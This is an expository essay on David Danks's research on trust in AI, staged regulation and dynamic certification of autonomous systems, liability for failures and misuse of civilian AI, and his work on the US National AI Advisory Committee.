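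Thick trust is harder to classify because "knowing why" is ambiguous. It can mean knowing what a system is designed to achieve, what information it uses and how it ranks possible outcomes. People can know all this about a machine without supposing that it feels anything. LaRosa and Danks say that thick trust in an artifact is possible, though much more common between people. Ryan could reply that this is still prediction, only from better information. That seems right, but the information helps in practice because people can use it to judge what the machine will do in untested conditions.

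"Knowing why" can also mean knowing that someone cares about you or accepts an obligation to you. Soldiers trust their comrades partly for this reason, and here Ryan's objection succeeds. Roff and Danks themselves say that autonomous weapons lack human beliefs and desires and are not moral agents. Their remedies could help soldiers understand a weapon well enough to decide when to use it, but could not make it loyal to them. Using the word "trust" is risky if it leads soldiers to expect that loyalty, or investigators to blame the weapon instead of the people who built and deployed it.

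Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, defend the word "trust" partly by arguing that AI systems are too irregular for mere reliance. In their view, reliance suits things that behave predictably, whereas uncertainty is an essential part of trust. But uncertainty alone cannot turn reliance into trust. A sailor who sets out when the weather looks uncertain takes a risk on it without trusting it. Their stronger argument is that people can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or tested it. Developers can make commitments and break them, so this kind of trust meets Ryan's conditions.

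### The people behind the system

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, include this in their account of AI assistants that plan and act for their users. A user's trust is justified if the available evidence gives good reason to think that the assistant and its developer are competent and have goals that fit the user's interests. The evidence should come from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight.

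This addresses a gap in the idea of thick trust. A traveller might know that an assistant recommends a certain hotel because it ranks hotels by price and location, but not know that its developer plans to start charging hotels for a higher ranking. The traveller would correctly understand today's recommendation but couldn't rely on that explanation to predict next year's.

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that distrust can be reasonable even when a system meets every official requirement. Suppose a health insurer uses a certified system to predict customers' future illnesses and charges those with high scores more. The insurer gains by overestimating the risks, so customers have a reason for distrust even if it has never done so. Improving the software would not remove that reason. *Trustworthy AI*, a commentary on an account that bases a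 system's obligations on its function, makes a similar point about systems that reliably perform a function hostile to the person affected.

Danks's account can cover these cases if the "why" behind a system includes its owner's purposes. But most of his examples, including the ball in the road, are about how the machine processes its surroundings, which the insurance customer might understand completely. Paaßen and colleagues also point out that people can both trust and distrust the same system. For example, they might trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others, which is close to warranted thin trust in practice.

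### What anyone knows about a system's reasons

Thick trust in a machine requires someone to find out why it acts as it does, but researchers disagree about how necessary this is. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe two ways of justifying reliance on an AI system. One is transparency, which means revealing the system's inner workings. The other is computational reliabilism, in which the workings may stay hidden and the justification comes from other signs that the outputs are sound, such as technical robustness and a good fit with established scientific practice.

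Reliabilism may be enough for a program that reads one type of scan under stable conditions. It is less helpful for an autonomous system in a new setting, since evidence of reliability usually comes from familiar settings. Danks made this point to Increment, saying explanation and transparency are valuable because people need them to trust a system in surprising circumstances.

Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, which may help a reader explain the answer and predict how the model would handle an unfamiliar case. But a model can also reach an answer without writing out its reasoning, and the reader then has less evidence for either task.

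Fluent conversation can also lead people to trust a system more than they have reason to. Manzini and colleagues review research suggesting that human-like behaviour in machines inspires trust and may even make up for low reliability in users' eyes. Danks's warning about the ball in the road applies more strongly to a machine that talks, because it gives people many more chances to imagine human reasons for what it does. In UC San Diego's *How Trustworthy is AI?* (2025), he says he is surprised by how willing people are to experiment with AI, and adds that "we probably shouldn't trust many of these systems right now".

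### When values change

On October 1, 2026, the University of Virginia announced that Danks had won an AI2050 Senior Fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, worth $1 million over three years. According to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* (2026), he will study how people and AI systems change each other's values. Developers try to build systems that reflect what people want, and Danks says he will investigate how AI is "reshaping our values, not merely reflecting them". The project is also meant to produce practical guidance for designing and governing AI.

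Other researchers have described parts of this loop. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that people's values and behaviour shape each other. *Position* (2024) argues that AI should evolve as people and society change, but acknowledges that AI's effect on human values remains uncertain.

Changing values make it harder to say when trust is warranted. If warranted trust depends partly on whether a system's priorities fit the truster's values, a change in those values can make trust unwarranted even when the system stays the same. LaRosa and Danks recount, for example, that patients in the West once expected doctors to decide for them, but that from the late 1980s many came to see themselves as partners in their care, partly because of the AIDS epidemic. A doctor who never asked what patients wanted could have lost their trust after this shift without practicing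 any differently.

The problem is worse when the system itself causes the change. Someone who values unplanned evenings might start using an assistant that fills every hour with activities and, after a year, come to prefer a full schedule. The assistant would then suit them well. Their trust in it would be warranted by their new values, which the assistant helped to create, but not by the values they had at the start.

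Holding the assistant to the user's original values would not solve this, because people sometimes change for the better, as patients arguably did when they began to question their doctors. Another test could be whether the user would approve of the change after learning how it came about, but that approval would be weaker evidence than it seems because the assistant would already have influenced the values behind it.

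## Proposals for regulation and advice to governments

Few passengers can find out why a self-driving car acts as it does. The company that built it knows more but has commercial reasons to keep its data private. Danks and London want a regulator with the power to demand that information and to decide where the car may drive. They first argued for this in a short opinion piece, *Regulating Autonomous Systems: Beyond Standards* (2017), and gave a fuller version in 2018.

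### Why performance standards are not enough

Governments usually approve cars and drivers separately. A car has to meet performance standards, such as braking within set limits under set conditions. A driver has to know the rules of the road and complete a simple test course, on the assumption that a person who can do this can also cope with other roads. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, and London and Danks (2018) argue in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that neither kind of test suits it.

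A performance standard requires a well-defined context. With ordinary cruise control, the driver supplies the context by checking that the road and traffic suit a fixed speed. An autonomous car must itself recognise what kind of situation it is in and choose behaviour to match. Testers cannot list all the situations, because people want autonomous systems precisely for those that nobody can specify in advance.

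In 2016 the US Department of Transportation proposed developing new metrics, thresholds and test procedures for automated vehicles. London and Danks object that these would still be pass-or-fail tests in fixed contexts. To write such a test, a regulator would need to know which features of a scene identify the context, whether the same features work in another city, whether the sensors can detect them in all conditions, and how quickly a car recovers after misreading them. Many of these questions had no answer when London and Danks wrote, though they do not think them unanswerable. They doubt that a standard for recognising contexts is possible.

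Their argument is weaker for vehicles that stay in simple surroundings. A shuttle on a closed loop might encounter so few kinds of situations that a conventional standard could cover them all.

### Approval in stages

London and Danks take their alternative from medicine. A new drug also enters a complicated and changing environment before anyone fully understands when or why it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this by approving drugs in stages and monitoring them afterwards.

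The regulator would approve what London and Danks call an "ensemble", which includes the car's hardware and software and the developer's assumptions about where the car will drive, how much conditions there will vary, and what the car should do in each situation. Their example is a delivery truck that carries packages from an airport to a few depots along controlled roads. If the company decides to send the same truck to any address in a city, it has a new ensemble and needs a new evaluation, even if the truck's hardware and software are unchanged. This would help with transfer context bias, since a developer would have to state the intended setting before an accident and could not redefine it afterward.

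Early-phase testing takes place in simulations and at closed physical sites. Developers vary the conditions systematically to find out where the car begins to fail, and they use the results to build a model that predicts which changes will cause problems. The regulator sees this model, along with the hardware and software, before the car goes onto real roads.

In transitional testing, the car drives on real roads under close supervision, in situations the developer chooses deliberately, beginning with ideal conditions and moving on to harder ones. London and Danks consider a claim such as two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative, because it leaves out where the car drove. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of those miles were in snow, and that the car crashes on average once in every 50,000 miles of snow. In 20,000 snowy miles it would be expected to have 0.4 crashes,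 and the chance of having none is about 67%, so a clean record would be weak evidence of how well the car handles snow.

Once the developer and the regulator agree that the car can operate independently in its chosen setting, confirmatory testing measures how reliably it does so. Trained engineers supervise at first and log every time they intervene. The car may need more testing after a repair, and the developer keeps reporting data after approval, as drug makers do. The 2017 version was similar. It went from simulated "pre-clinical trials" to limited road use with human "co-pilots", and then to monitored testing under permits, according to Rea (2017) in *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue*.

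The regulator could block sales, order changes to approved cars, and compel developers to disclose all their data while keeping trade secrets confidential. With public involvement, it would also set benchmarks for each context, such as a tolerable accident rate. London and Danks expect disclosure to support trust because the regulator would learn roughly why a car performs as it does, which is the knowledge thick trust requires. Passengers mostly would not have this knowledge, so they would be trusting the regulator's judgment, much as soldiers might trust a weapon's specialist handler.

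### What dynamic certification certifies

Danks later worked out the idea in more technical detail with engineers in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes that a regulator certify a system for specific pairs of use and context. A drone might be allowed to deliver packages in a suburb but not in a city centre. The regulator and the developer would revise the list of permitted pairs as they learned more.

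The three stages remain, but developers can move between them in any direction. Developers begin with a provisional description of the system's modules, the contexts it should handle, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations it should withstand. They can revise any part of this description after a test. They can also start before the system exists, when changes are easiest, by building a mathematical model of it.

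Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that needs a wireless connection. If the drone loses its signal, it lands where it is, possibly on a delivery robot working in the same streets. They model the area as a grid and use a parametric Markov decision process, which represents a series of choices with partly random outcomes and leaves some of the probabilities as unknowns. Here the unknowns are *p*₁, the probability of losing the signal, and *p*₂, the probability of getting it back. The safety requirement is that the drone never lands on the robot before reaching its goal. For each pair of values, a program finds the flying strategy most likely to meet this requirement and calculates its probability of success.

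At first the designer might assume that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, in which case the model gives a success rate of at least about 93%. If later tests show that they differ, the designer recalculates with the model. The result could, for example, limit the drone to places where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. In the example, a suburb might meet this limit, but a city might not, because its concrete buildings weaken the signal.

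A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a safety requirement becomes a limit of this kind. Suppose the drone crosses ten blocks, has a probability *p*₁ of losing its signal over each, and lands on the robot in 2% of its landings. The chance of a delivery without a collision is (1 − 0.02*p*₁)¹⁰, which is about 97% when *p*₁ is 0.15 and about 90% when it is 0.5. A regulator that required 95% could approve the drone wherever *p*₁ was below about 0.26, which someone could check by measuring the signal.

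The company could also change the drone or its surroundings by fitting a better radio, paying for more signal towers, or having the drone land only on rooftops, where there are no robots. With rooftop landings, the drone succeeds whatever *p*₁ and *p*₂ are, but it may have to wait a long time for the robot to leave the delivery point. The designer might then need to add battery charge to the model.

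Confirmatory testing can also catch a failure that this calculation would miss, in which a system works exactly as designed but its definition of success differs from its users'. Bakirtzis and colleagues think such mismatches often appear only when untrained people start using the system, so they want close monitoring at first and less of it later.

The later chapter by Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, applies dynamic certification to robots and other AI systems with bodies. A regulator might first permit a drone to fly over rural areas in daylight, then allow night flights or flights over more populated areas after it performs well. The regulator could also restrict or revoke permission if performance declined or a new risk emerged. The chapter also notes that monitoring across different populations can reveal biases that develop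 over time, which a single test before launch would miss. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the process as one that "terminates yet starts again", because the system's surroundings keep changing.

### Cost, consent and feasibility

London and Danks accept that their proposed regulator would be more intrusive than existing ones and would probably slow some development. They reply that society already accepts these drawbacks in drug regulation, because harmful or useless drugs waste money and damage health, and patients cannot judge them unaided. Buyers can respond to an unreliable phone by switching brands, but a self-driving car that fails can kill people. Strict approval could also help careful developers, since accidents involving cheap, badly made cars might turn the public against all self-driving cars.

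They conclude that the benefits probably outweigh the delay, but they estimate neither. The comparison with drugs can also support faster approval, because patients suffer when a good drug arrives late. If self-driving cars would prevent many deaths, as London himself suggested they might, then people would also die because of slow approval. Staged approval reduces this harm by letting a car operate on easy roads while tests continue on harder ones.

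Software updates also complicate the proposal. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changes, but a developer may change a car's software many times a year, whereas an approved drug remains the same compound. A workable version of the proposal would need a rule for telling small changes from large ones.

Consent is harder to deal with. Patients agree to join a drug trial, but pedestrians and other drivers do not agree to share the road with a car that is still being tested. London and Danks call this a legitimate concern, but reply that laboratories cannot reproduce everything that happens on a road, so some testing on the public is inevitable, and it is better to have a regulator that can stop it. This is a good argument for supervising the tests, but it does not show that the people exposed to the risk have accepted it.

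Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that dynamic certification is feasible even though the system, its uses and its surroundings keep changing, because a model does not have to cover everything. It can concentrate on behaviour that leads to losses and leave the rest to physical tests, and regulators can simplify the environment where necessary. But people can only model dangers they have recognised, and the drone's designer might never think of, say, children chasing it. Physical tests might reveal the omission, which is one reason to use them alongside the model.

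The 2024 chapter is more cautious about whether dynamic certification is ready for use. It calls for better simulations of pedestrians, clearer ways to measure uncertainty, and standards precise enough for engineers to apply. It warns that without these, dynamic certification could become a checklist that merely repeats the current practice of deploying systems and monitoring them.

London and Danks mostly set politics aside. They expect resistance because the costs would fall on a few developers while the benefits would be spread across the public, and they acknowledge that the industry might come to control its regulator.

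### Who is accountable when a system fails

A regulator can reduce failures, but someone still has to answer for those that happen. In the University of Virginia's 2026 interview *Who's responsible when AI makes mistakes?*, Danks warns against always assigning that responsibility to a human. He describes a radiologist who has to sign off every AI diagnosis but has no time to question it. The radiologist becomes a scapegoat, accountable for errors without having contributed meaningfully to the diagnosis.

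Accountability works better for the military commanders in Danks's earlier example, because a commander who can inspect a weapon and refuse to launch it has real control over the risk. The threat of blame cannot make diagnoses safer when radiologists lack that control because they have no time to read the scans in their queue.

Danks would rather have the companies that make these systems bear some of the liability. Nearly every country already has product liability law, and a company that does not want the risk could negotiate with its customers over who bears it. He expects the question of liability to arise first with home robots and self-driving cars, and to need an answer within five to ten years. If an empty car causes an accident, the law could hold the owner or the maker liable, or require separate insurance for the self-driving system.

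Danks also thinks product liability may be insufficient for systems that act in surprising ways without direct prompting. He tentatively suggests that some systems may need a form of legal personhood, as corporations have, so that they can carry insurance or own property that a court could seize. This could guarantee victims some compensation. But it could also divert responsibility from the maker, as Ryan fears, if the system's insurance were too small to cover the harm and the maker were not liable for the rest.

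### Uses the maker did not intend

Product liability is easiest to apply when people use a product roughly as its maker expected. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, consider civilian AI that ends up in war or other conflicts. They argue that developers are morally responsible for "reasonably foreseeable" uses, even those they neither intended nor foresaw.

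Two examples illustrate the principle. Suppose a machine will kill a stranger if you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, and you don't know this. If you happen to breathe at that rate, you help cause a death but are not to blame for it. If you throw a rock at someone's head, you are to blame for the injury even if you never thought about it, because you could easily have foreseen it.

Trusilo and Danks discuss the military use of civilian AI. In Ukraine, people have used commercial facial recognition to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on an adapted version of an open language model from EleutherAI, although there is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war. Trusilo and Danks add that civilian systems may become lawful military targets once armies depend on them, and that states or armed groups can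 use them for disinformation and other hostile acts short of war.

A developer might object that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for an assault. Trusilo and Danks answer that AI differs from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses because it can improve almost every other technology. An aircraft engine can help a missile fly, but AI can help design the missile, choose its target and coordinate the attack. This shows that AI could do more harm, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the misuse of hammers is foreseeable too. The argument depends more on what a developer can do about the risk, and Trusilo and Danks say that reasonable precautions can reduce or remove a developer's responsibility for misuse.

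They recommend three precautions:

- **Capability testing.** Before release, developers would compare how well experts and non-experts perform a task with the system's help. For example, they could ask college students and experienced commanders to plan a military operation, to see how much the system adds to an untrained person's abilities.
- **Watermarks.** Developers would put hidden marks in a model's internal numbers and in its outputs, so that investigators could trace a harmful system back to the original model. Marks in the numbers help only if the investigators can get hold of the model.
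- **Monitoring and reporting.** Companies would watch for conflict-related uses and report them through a system run by government.

The monitoring proposal has a gap because a company cannot monitor a downloaded model running on a private computer. Trusilo and Danks also dismiss privacy objections too quickly. They argue that companies already make money from user data, but that does not show that users would be wrong to object to more surveillance. They believe all three measures are technically possible but are less hopeful about the politics.

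Trusilo and Danks's principle depends heavily on the word "reasonably", which they do not define precisely. If nearly every civilian system could foreseeably help in a conflict, developers cannot use foreseeability alone to decide which risks deserve the most attention. Trusilo and Danks returned to the subject in *Multi-Use AI and Moral Responsibility* (2026).

### The National AI Advisory Committee

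Danks has also advised the US government directly through the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), created under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which provides administrative support, says the committee's subjects include American competitiveness, the state of AI science, the workforce, and "issues related to accountability and legal rights".

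In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce named the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, who came from universities, companies, non-profits and civil society. Danks served alongside people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The law that created the committee called for a subcommittee on law enforcement, whose topics would include bias.

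The committee published its first annual report in May 2023. Some of its later recommendations, listed in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), resemble parts of the regulatory proposals. In November 2023 it recommended adverse event reporting, long used in drug safety, to monitor emerging risks from AI. In May 2024 it called for public summary reports on the use of high-risk AI, and in September 2024 it made recommendations on field testing AI tools for law enforcement. Field tests can reveal transfer context bias. The committee made these recommendations collectively, so the resemblance does not establish that Danks proposed them.

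According to UC San Diego, Danks's three-year term began on April 15, 2022, so it was due to end in April 2025. The rules allowed a second term, but later biographies describe his membership in the past tense.

On January 28, 2025, the committee approved a draft report for the second Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. The draft, NAIAC (2025), covers ten areas, including education, health, small business and law enforcement. None of the ten headings mentions bias, and the introduction emphasizes competitiveness most. But the draft also recommends a framework for evaluating and testing the AI models that government agencies use, and more funding for the science of AI safety.

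The committee had voted to finalise the report by March 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). The report was to go to NIST and the commerce secretary, and then to the White House. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing to inform possible legislation reauthorising the 2020 Act, according to the hearing charter, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).
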